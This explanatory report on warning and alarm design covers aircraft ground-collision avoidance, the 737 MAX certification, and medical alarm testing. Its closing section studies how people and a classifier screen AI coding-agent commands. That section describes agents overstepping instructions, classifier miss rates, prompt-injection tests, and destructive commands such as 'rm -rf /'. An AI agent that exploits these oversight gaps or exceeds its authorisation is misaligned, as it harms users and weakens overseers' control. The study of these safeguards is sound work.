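An automatic system can intervene later than a warning must sound. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second. The radius of a 5 g pull-up is roughly the speed squared divided by 4 g, or about 1,020 metres, so the aircraft loses about 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 140 metres while it levels out. It also loses 100 metres for every second before the pull-up begins. A pilot who needs two seconds to recognise a warning and react must therefore hear it 340 metres above the ground, where many pilots would still be flying safely and on purpose.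 The autopilot can avoid interrupting those pilots because it doesn't have to act until 140 metres, plus a margin for the roll and for measurement errors.

To set the timing of automatic recoveries, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rated their anxiety. The engineers could then work out how late a recovery had to begin for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as an automatic recovery approaches, which let them see what the system was about to do.

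The designers of the ground collision avoidance system ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, though it is the system's purpose, because so few flights are at risk of one. In an invented example, a collision threatens ten flights in a million, pilots save themselves on five of them, and the system would save four of the rest. If the system also caused a crash on one ordinary flight in 250,000, it would cause as many crashes as it prevented. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to an open-source version, explains that this is why the system switches itself off when it cannot verify its sensors.

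### How good is its record?

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic pull-up system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student in Arizona who fainted during a hard turn, when no warning could have helped him. He came round after the system had begun to pull the aircraft up.

The total should be treated with caution because it comes from a company that developed the system. An executive gave the same figures, as a minimum, in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s. But parts of the company's web page date from about 2019, so the number may be out of date. Experts can also disagree about whether a pilot would have recovered anyway. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing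 in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which use a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground in the more than eight years since Auto GCAS was introduced. The Air Force classified the Michigan crash as this kind of accident, so the claim can be true only if it covers just the aircraft with the system and the Michigan jet did not yet have it. Even with Auto GCAS, that pilot might have had no protection. The F-35's version needs satellite navigation, according to the Air Force's research laboratory, and a system that detects unreliable measurements of the aircraft's attitude will switch itself off. A failure that blanks a pilot's displays could therefore disable Auto GCAS too.

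Still, the evidence for Auto GCAS is stronger than the evidence for most warnings in earlier sections, because some of the pilots it saved could not have responded to any signal.

### Automatic descent and landing

Automatic descent can also protect a crew who misread the cabin pressure horn. Some business jets and newer airliners can descend automatically if the cabin altitude is too high and the pilots do not act. On Helios 522, such a system would not have depended on anyone identifying the horn. It would have had to avoid mountains and other traffic below, which makes a descent harder to automate than a short pull-up.

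The public record for light aircraft is much thinner than for fighters. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Garmin's Autoland, which can fly a light aircraft to a suitable airport and land it, took over. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, controllers could not reach the pilots, and the system radioed the control tower itself. The pilots had stayed conscious, however. Eurocom's *Исторически успех* (2026) reports the operator's account that they put on their oxygen masks at once, deliberately left the system in control and were ready to take over if it went wrong.

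Garmin called this the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency, more than five years after the FAA certified it. The flight is good evidence that the system can land an aircraft after a loss of pressure, but one flight with two conscious pilots doesn't show how often Autoland would save an unconscious crew.

### When automation is the better choice

The main objection to automatic protection is that it adds its own failures and modes. A faulty sensor can make it act when it should not, as it did with MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, so the aircraft has a protected mode and an unprotected one. Edwards Air Force Base reports that pilots have a checklist item to make sure it is on, but they could answer that item inattentively, as happened with the 737's pressurisation checks.

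People may also change their behaviour because they expect a rescue. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts Auto GCAS too much could fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. In private flying, a safety committee has warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining flying skill can contribute to fatal collisions with the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). However, Auto GCAS leaves pilots with nearly all their usual practice because it acts for only a few seconds in an emergency, whereas an ordinary autopilot is in use for most of a flight.

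NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, notes in a discussion of automatic collision avoidance that airline pilots insist on having the final authority. The escape manoeuvre is also harder to choose on an airliner than on a fighter. The FAA VAIL Project explains that fighters can almost always climb away, but slower aircraft may have to turn left or right instead, so the program has to choose which manoeuvre to make as well as when to make it.

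Automation is the better choice when a person is likely to be too slow or unable to act, and when one response is safe in nearly every case. A burner cut-out for low water meets both conditions, because a false activation would at worst leave a hotel without heat. Automatic shutdown of the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island would not have met the second, because the right action depended on a diagnosis. The automatic protection should have its own sensor, and the operator should be able to see when it is off. An override is sensible unless using it is the most likely error. If the two conditions are not met, it is safer for the machine to gain time, for example by stopping a climb, and leave the diagnosis to a person.

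### Why "Are you sure?" is weak protection

Many designers add a confirmation step, which is easy to include and can catch an accidental press of the wrong button. It does little for someone who has misread the situation, because the same mistaken belief will usually lead them to confirm the action. In THERP's terms, the dependence between the two decisions is close to complete.

In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii sent the public a false alert of a missile attack. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) says that, from the employee's point of view, this was a mistake rather than a slip. The Federal Communications Commission criticised the software for using the same interface and confirmation wording for drills and real alerts. It also criticised letting one employee both issue and confirm an alert.

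Confirmation also works badly for slips if people see it often. Course notes from Calvin University describe the capture error, in which a frequent sequence of actions takes over from a rarer one, as when someone sets out for another destination and walks to school instead. If a computer asks for confirmation after every deletion, "delete, yes" becomes a single habit, like the train driver's press of the button.

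The early large-scale evidence came from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Chrome users clicked through about 70 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate, and Firefox users about 33 per cent. Users of both clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. People therefore heeded many warnings, and their response depended on the kind of warning and its design. Some of those who clicked through certificate warnings were probably right to do so, because certificate errors often appeared on harmless sites.

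In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues looked for habituation more directly by showing people repeated warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in visual areas fell sharply, starting with the second showing. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention better. Changing a warning's appearance may keep people reading for longer, but it gives them no new reason to doubt a mistaken belief.

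A useful confirmation has to bring in information the person did not use the first time. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety* describes a scheduling site on which half the members of a group marked the times they were busy instead of free. "Submit these times?" would probably not have stopped them, but "You are free on Tuesday at three" might have. For a missile alert, a second employee could check with the military before the system releases the message.

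Undo lets people reverse an action after the result has shown that it was wrong, whereas a confirmation comes before the action, when they still think it is right. Undo also adds no extra step when the action was correct. But the person has to notice the error in time, and some effects cannot be reversed. Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert, and by then people had already run for shelter. Irreversible actions, including those an AI agent takes outside the computer it runs on, need a check that can stop them before they happen.

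## How can designers find out before an accident that a warning will be misread?

Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, Boeing tested in a simulator whether pilots could cope if a surface on the tail moved without their command. Boeing did not simulate the warnings that the fault causing this movement would also set off. It classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". In 2018 and 2019, two crews faced this movement in flight. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

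### Boeing's test

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a steep angle of attack. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors reported too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

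The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes a test in which Boeing made a simulator's stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see a wheel turning beside them, feel the control column grow heavier and watch the nose drop. Boeing said it wanted to study how pilots responded to this movement, whatever its cause. An advantage of this approach is that one test covers every fault that could move the stabiliser.

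In flight, however, whatever causes the movement may have other effects. A false angle reading also activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also brings up alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing included none of these effects in the test.

Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions about pilots, among others:

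- They readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it with the normal controls without a special procedure.
- They need no exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions about how pilots would respond for all its models, and they were consistent with federal rules and FAA guidance. They mattered because equipment must meet stricter requirements when a hazard is classified as more serious. If Boeing had expected pilots to respond late or wrongly, it might have had to raise the hazard's classification and design MCAS to a higher standard.

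### What three crews faced

The false reading occurred on three flights, two of them by the same Lion Air aircraft.

| | Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Warnings | Stick shaker, airspeed and altitude alerts | The same | The same, and a master caution |
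| Response to the nose-down movements | Countered several, then used the cutout switches | Countered more than 20 in six minutes, the last few only partly | Countered one partly and one fully, then apparently used the cutout switches |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, killing 189 | Crashed, killing 157 |

The cutout switches disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. They are part of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which Boeing expected pilots to recognise from continuous nose-down movement. But MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds at a time and paused after the pilots trimmed against it, so the movement may have looked less like the runaway they had learned about.

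The first crew showed that pilots could solve the problem, but they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself only after it had done so several times. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew also worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes. The alerts for those faults were accurate, but they drew attention away from the most urgent problem, as the cooling lights had on Helios 522.

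Misreading the warnings does not fully explain the Ethiopian crash. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the switches had also disabled the electric trim, which was the quickest way to correct it. The pilots therefore had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact the electric trim worked again, which suggests that someone had turned the trim motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

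Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a false angle reading and instruct pilots to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. The first remedy was an instruction, as it had been after Helios, and it did not prevent the second crash.

### The seven recommendations

NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations that September. In substance, they asked it to:

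1. make Boeing reassess the MAX with every alert that could accompany an uncommanded movement, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed;
2. require the same of manufacturers of all other airliners certified in the United States;
3. tell foreign regulators about the problem;
4. develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures;
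5. write those methods into its regulations and guidance;
6. develop standards for tools that help pilots see which failure to deal with first;
7. require such tools on airliners.

The fourth recommendation is the most important for finding misread warnings early, because it concerns aircraft not yet designed. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already pointed out the lack of good methods in 2002. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but it left the FAA to develop them. A month after the recommendations, the NTSB's chairman told a Senate committee that the FAA was still using the process that had approved MCAS (Sumwalt, 2019, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*).

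The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too steep. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From the end of 2022, the law barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner type unless its alerting system helped the crew decide which failure to deal with first, much as the last two recommendations had proposed. Congress then exempted the two MAX models still awaiting approval, but required upgrades to the MAX family, including another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning. The exemption kept the flight decks of the MAX models alike, which helps pilots who fly several of them, but it also kept the older alerting system in new aircraft.

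### Trials that yield a confusion matrix

The cheapest test is to play people the alarms and ask what each one means. Their answers form a confusion matrix, a table showing how often people mistake each alarm for another. How much the matrix can show depends on how the test is set up. When the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, offered draft hospital alarms for testing, researchers first had to submit a plan. AAMI's *Alarm Sounds Review* (2018) asked what they would measure, whom they would test and how many, how they would play the sounds and how they would analyse the answers.

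A listening test can detect only the kinds of misreading that its questions cover. In *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*, a study of a hospital's old and new monitor sounds, participants heard nine alarms over operating-room noise and gave the priority of each. Their answers could show that they mistook an urgent alarm for a minor one, but not that they mistook a heart alarm for a breathing alarm. The alarms played from a laptop whose loudness had not been calibrated, so the test was also a poor guide to whether staff would hear them on a ward.

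A confusion matrix can record only the confusions that the trial allows. A test that offered only cockpit warnings as answers would have missed the 737 crew's mistake of taking the pressure horn for a mobile phone. A better trial would include everyday sounds from the room, let people answer "none of these" and ask what they would do next. In the hotel, a caretaker who calls the low-water alarm "the boiler thing" but shuts off the burner has understood it well enough.

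The categories may also be wrong. Edworthy points out that the eight categories in the medical alarm standard are nearly forty years old and roughly represent the ways a patient might die. A single ventilator problem can involve three of them: ventilation, oxygenation and the heart. Nurses could identify every sound correctly in a test and still not know whether to look at the machine or the patient. The standard therefore suggests a procedure for finding out which categories would be useful to staff.

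### What the medical standard requires

Annex H of IEC 60601-1-8, "Validation of auditory icons", covers testing. According to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance rather than requirements. Its table gives the performance of seven icons and three pointers. Edworthy says it covers how easily people learned and located the sounds, how they performed in simulations and how audible the sounds were. A manufacturer can test its own alarm and compare its scores with those in the table.

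The comparison is fair only if the manufacturer repeats the original procedure. For example, a new sound that nurses name correctly after an hour's training is not necessarily better than an icon that students named after one hearing.

Manufacturers can also avoid the comparison. Under the amended standard, IEC accepts any of three kinds of alarm:

- the icons and pointers, as the standard specifies them;
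- alarms that use a different technology, such as speech, if the manufacturer has validated them, for example in a real or simulated clinical setting;
- tones that stay within set limits for timing and frequency.

Only the second option explicitly requires validation. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy this clause with a set of tones that nobody has tried to tell apart, and measuring a tone's pulses in milliseconds cannot show whether a nurse will know what the tone means. The standard does refer to a separate standard on usability engineering, which may lead some manufacturers to test the device anyway.

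### Simulating the fault instead of the symptom

Boeing's test had a different weakness. It presented one symptom clearly, while the crews had to find that symptom among several. A simulator trial can avoid this by introducing the fault where it would really begin. For the hotel's boiler room, it might work like this:

1. An engineer lists the faults that could leave the boiler short of water, such as a blown fuse, a closed valve or a jammed float.
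2. The engineer simulates each fault at its source and lets the system produce whatever alarms follow.
3. Caretakers who had no part in the design respond without knowing which fault to expect.
4. An observer records their first action and how long it took, then compares both with what the designers assumed.

If a fuse blew, the caretaker would hear the low-water alarm among messages about the pump, the flow and the tank. If he goes to replace the fuse first, the designers learn how he responds to the alarm when it comes with other messages, which testing it alone would not have shown.

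Designers are poor test participants because they know what each alarm means and which fault is coming. Experienced test pilots may also respond faster than newly qualified first officers. The designers should decide in advance what result would make them change the design. Otherwise, they can too easily blame each wrong response on the person who made it.

Simulations can also measure the burden of an alarm set. After the trial of hospital icons, the anaesthetists rated their fatigue and workload. Edworthy reports that those who used the icons felt less frustrated and less drained than those who used the old melodies. Such ratings are weaker evidence than response times, but they may reveal that a set people can manage for 20 minutes would exhaust them over a whole shift.

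### Checking every overlap by computer

Some failures depend on such exact timing that a trial is unlikely to produce them. Two hospital alarms that are clear on their own may still make a third inaudible when their notes coincide. If eight alarms can each start at any moment, nobody could play every combination to a listener.

Bolton (2024), in *A Formal Approach to Detecting and Correcting Simultaneous Masking*, used a model checker, a kind of program that can also find hidden autopilot modes, to search the combinations of alarm timings. The model represents each alarm as a series of notes and pauses and lets it start at any time. Whenever a note starts or stops, the program calculates from the pitch and volume of the other notes whether a listener could still hear the alarm being checked. If the alarm can be hidden, the program returns starting times that hide it. Otherwise, it proves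 that the alarm stays audible, provided that the model of hearing is right.

Several sounds together hide more than their combined power would suggest. If two maskers (sounds that hide another) would each hide anything weaker than *I*<sub>1</sub> and *I*<sub>2</sub>, the usual rule for their joint effect is

*I* = (*I*<sub>1</sub><sup>α</sup> + *I*<sub>2</sub><sup>α</sup>)<sup>1/α</sup>.

Bolton sets α at 0.33 for tones. At that value, two equal maskers raise the threshold about eightfold, or 9 decibels, compared with one masker alone. Adding their power would raise it by only 3 decibels.

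The team applied the method to the standard's old melodies. When all the alarms were equally loud, it took at least four others to completely hide a high-priority alarm. But the standard allows alarms on one device to differ by 10 decibels, and at that difference two others could completely hide the general, drug or equipment-failure alarm. Alarms on different devices can differ by more, and the medium-priority temperature alarm alone could hide a heart alarm 16 decibels quieter.

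The melodies share a rhythm, so two that start together overlap note for note. When the team gave each alarm slightly different note and pause lengths, all within the standard's limits, no combination of high-priority alarms could completely hide another at any volume tested, though they could still hide some of its notes. Patterson had recommended distinctive rhythms so that people would not confuse alarms, but these rhythms also help people hear the alarms. Bolton advises hospitals to keep alarms of equal priority equally loud, because turning one up may hide another.

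The team tested the model's predictions on 28 nursing students, who judged whether a given alarm was present among other sounds. The students missed about a third of the alarms that the model predicted they could hear and almost half of those it predicted they could not. These figures support a weaker conclusion than Bolton's, which is that masking can make the alarms inaudible. The students reported an alarm in roughly 30 per cent of trials without one. If they had heard nothing of the masked alarms, they should have reported those about 30 per cent of the time too, but they did so about 50 per cent of the time. The model therefore seems good at finding combinations of sounds that make an alarm harder to hear, but some listeners may still hear an alarm that it classes as masked. It also cannot show whether a nurse who hears an alarm will recognise it.

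The team built the method into a desktop program, the Medical Alarm Audibility System Checker, for designers without training in formal proofs. The slowest analyses took days to run, which is short compared with the time needed to develop a medical device.

### What sixty clean trials can prove

Suppose the hotel replaces its low-water beeper with a bell and plays the bell to 60 caretakers, once each. Nobody confuses it with another alarm. The true rate of confusion could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a confusion is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

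*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials, none with a confusion | Upper 95 per cent bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If nobody misreads the warning in 60 trials, the true misreading rate may be close to zero, but it could still be one in 20. At that rate, crews in an airline fleet with 200 real pressure warnings a year would misread ten of them.

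The table applies to each alarm separately. If the 60 trials are spread evenly over ten alarms, each alarm gets only six trials, and the bound for each is 39 per cent.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose that one person in ten always confuses the bell with another alarm and everyone else always gets it right. If six people hear it ten times each, there is a 53 per cent chance (0.9<sup>6</sup>) that none of them is a person who confuses it, and the result is again 60 trials without an error. The hotel needs to test more people, because more repetitions with the same six would not help.

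Small tests are much better at exposing bad designs than at proving good ones. In the boiler room's confusion matrix, the caretaker mistook the low-water beeper for the tank alarm 38 times in 100. At that rate, ten trials would have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one mistake. But showing that a redesign has cut a rare confusion from 4 to 2 per cent would take over 1,000 trials of each version. So a designer with a small budget should run a short trial early, fix the problems it reveals and test again.

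### Why laboratory results may flatter a design

These calculations apply to test conditions, which are usually easier than those at work. Participants know that alarms are coming. In the hospital-icon simulation, they had just learned the sounds and had to turn to a computer and name each one as it played. The students Edworthy and colleagues tested online had only three alarms to tell apart. A nurse near the end of a night shift has more alarms to tell apart and no reason to expect a rare one.

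Difficulties can also add up to more than their separate effects suggest. In the study of how well people locate auditory icons, Edworthy reports these scores:

| Other task | In silence | In intensive-care noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 86% |
| Reading | 86% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 75% |

Reading alone caused a loss of 4 percentage points, as did noise alone, but together they caused a loss of 14. A designer who had tested the two conditions separately would have expected a loss of about 8. Boeing's test carried the same risk, because pilots who can handle a moving stabiliser and a stick shaker separately may not manage both at once.

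Laboratory tests can also be too harsh. Patterson's beginners, for example, had no instruments to look at and no colleague to correct them. A low laboratory score is therefore a reason to investigate the warning, but it doesn't predict how often people will misread it at work.

The best way to test a warning on people who aren't expecting it is to surprise them. An airline could sound the pressure horn during a simulator session that the crew believes is about something else, preferably late in the day and months after their last practice. This works only once with each crew, because afterwards they will expect the horn. Getting 60 independent responses therefore takes 60 crews, which is presumably why researchers more often play many alarms to a few people.

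### What incident reports add

Once an alarm is in use, thousands of people hear it when they are tired, busy and not expecting it. Their reports of confusion can reveal problems that did not come up in any trial, as happened with the 737's pressure horn years before the Helios crash. These reports can't show what proportion of alarms are misread unless someone also counts how often the alarm sounded.

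Automatic logs can supply part of that count. They record when an alarm sounded and when someone silenced it, but not what the person thought it meant. They may also have gaps, because the medical standard allows a device to stop processing a signal while its alarm is switched off or paused. IEC notes that the log cannot then record the alarms that would have occurred.

A crew's report that lists only the alerts can also mislead. After the first Lion Air flight, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a light for a third system, according to the NTSB. An engineer given that list would probably look for a fault in the instruments, although the greater danger was that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down. A reporting form could collect the missing information by asking what the crew first thought was wrong, what changed their minds and what the aircraft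 did without their command.

Such reports can also supply the scenario for the next simulator trial. After the Lion Air crash, the flight recorder held the full combination of warnings and movements from both flights. An airline could have put 20 crews through that combination without notice. If one crew in five was prone to respond wrongly, there would have been a 99 per cent chance of at least one crew doing so. The trial would also have tested the FAA's new instructions, which the crews had received by then.

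## Do people catch dangerous actions when AI agents ask for approval?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out, for example by editing files and running commands on someone's computer. Before a step that might do harm, many agents ask the person for permission with an approval prompt. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, needed permission by default to run commands, edit files, and read files outside the folder where it started. Before running a command, the agent displays it and waits for the person to allow or reject it.

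An approval prompt is an alert, since someone has to read and judge it. But a gas alarm sounds when its sensor detects a possible danger, whereas an approval prompt appears whenever the agent reaches a certain kind of step, and most of those steps are routine. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and every command needed approval, only 0.1 per cent of prompts would be true warnings, compared with 1 per cent of alarms from the rare-danger detector.

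A dangerous command can also look much like a routine one. Programmers often type `rm -rf dist/` to delete the output of an earlier build, while `rm -rf /` tells the computer to delete everything on it. Sometimes the two look identical. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that tidies a project before rebuilding it. In one folder it removes only old build files, but in another, where a project file defines the command differently, it also removes the source code and its history. The approval prompt is the same in both folders, so it fails the test for hidden modes.

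### A planted command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command when they were not expecting one. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and a research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text had changed.

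Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (here a second language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides in place of the person. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
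| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 937 commands and missed 116. A tester checking the commands it allowed would have caught only six more. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

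This decline is the best evidence so far of approval fatigue, the form of alarm fatigue in which people approve requests with less and less attention. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. They may have picked up the habit of approving requests in earlier work. The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have contained more of them, unless Anthropic assigned the moment of the switch at random.

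### What people approve in ordinary use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and concludes that many are clicking by reflex. This does not follow from the approval rate alone, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Evidently they are willing to read some of the agent's messages and object to them. However, someone can reject a plan because they dislike its choice of method, for example, without having noticed any danger. The 39 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often users detect dangerous steps, and nobody planted such steps in the plans to find out.

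Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts rather than read them. In June 2026, about half of the users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

### Would people do better with their own code?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was replacing prompts with auto mode for most subscribers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Anthropic's interest in the result is a reason to look for outside evidence, but not a reason to dismiss a trial with many participants and a simple outcome.

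The setting is a more serious limitation. The testers had nothing of their own to lose and did not know the project well enough to tell what was out of place. A programmer working on a company's live database has more reason to read a prompt and a better chance of understanding it, so the study may overstate how often such programmers would miss a dangerous command. It could also understate this, because people who know they are being evaluated may take more care, and a command swapped in from outside probably fitted the task badly, which should have made it easier to notice.

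Many programmers who carefully check an agent's code admit to being less careful when it asks for approval to act. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67 per cent of other developers. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70 per cent against 43), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

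In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Nearly half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so practitioners are probably less careful than these answers suggest.

Anthropic also compared real sessions, on users' own projects, that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have differed in the work they did, and a language model graded the harm.

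*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest sign that people can do better. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and about 6 per cent of the other actions.

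Any of several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned something the user had not asked for. The actions were also milder, and a person may find it easier to refuse an unwanted purchase than to recognise a destructive command.

### How good is the classifier?

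A reviewer who rejected every prompt would catch every dangerous command, so under signal detection theory a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's study gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system by Anthropic, reports how often it blocks safe actions. Auto mode allows edits inside the project and harmless steps such as reading files without running the classifier. For everything else, the classifier has a fast first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flagged. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the safe ones, and the second reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

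However, the complete system missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 6.6 per cent for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not given the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

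Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, a classifier with these rates would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 safe ones, so roughly one block in six would be right. A person who caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and rejected 3 per cent of all prompts would reject 3,000 prompts, of which about 14 would be dangerous. The 13.6 per cent comes from the study and the 3 per cent from ordinary use, where people also reject commands for reasons other than danger, but the comparison still suggests that the classifier has a large advantage on obvious cases.

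Auto mode's advantage shrinks when the scope or risk of an action is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode, and its 128 tasks were deliberately unclear in this way. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which its classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3 per cent of the unacceptable ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones.

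| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions stopped | Other actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Planted commands | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | The same planted commands | 89% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Real actions at Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Unclear tasks, judged actions only | 30% | 32% |
| People without software jobs | Yan's simulated day | 60% | 6% |

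In the fourth row, auto mode stopped acceptable actions about as often as unacceptable ones, so its decisions gave almost no information about whether an action was acceptable. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the harder tasks and do not see a contradiction. They also tested the version available in April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the projects it protects.

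Anthropic also commissioned outside tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file try to take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded even without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

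### A game with 409,000 decisions

The largest collection of human decisions comes from a browser game in which players approve or reject an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the game's author and published on scalex.dev, analyses about 409,000 decisions from about 40,000 plays.

| Kind of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
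| Lasting changes to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Access outside the task, such as reading stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players recognised the commands that looked dangerous but missed three times as many harmful commands that only read a file. A password stolen that way can do as much harm as a deleted folder. Players also blocked the harmless `rm -rf dist/` 45 per cent of the time, presumably because it resembles a destructive command. People confused Patterson's cockpit sounds in the same way when the sounds shared a conspicuous feature.

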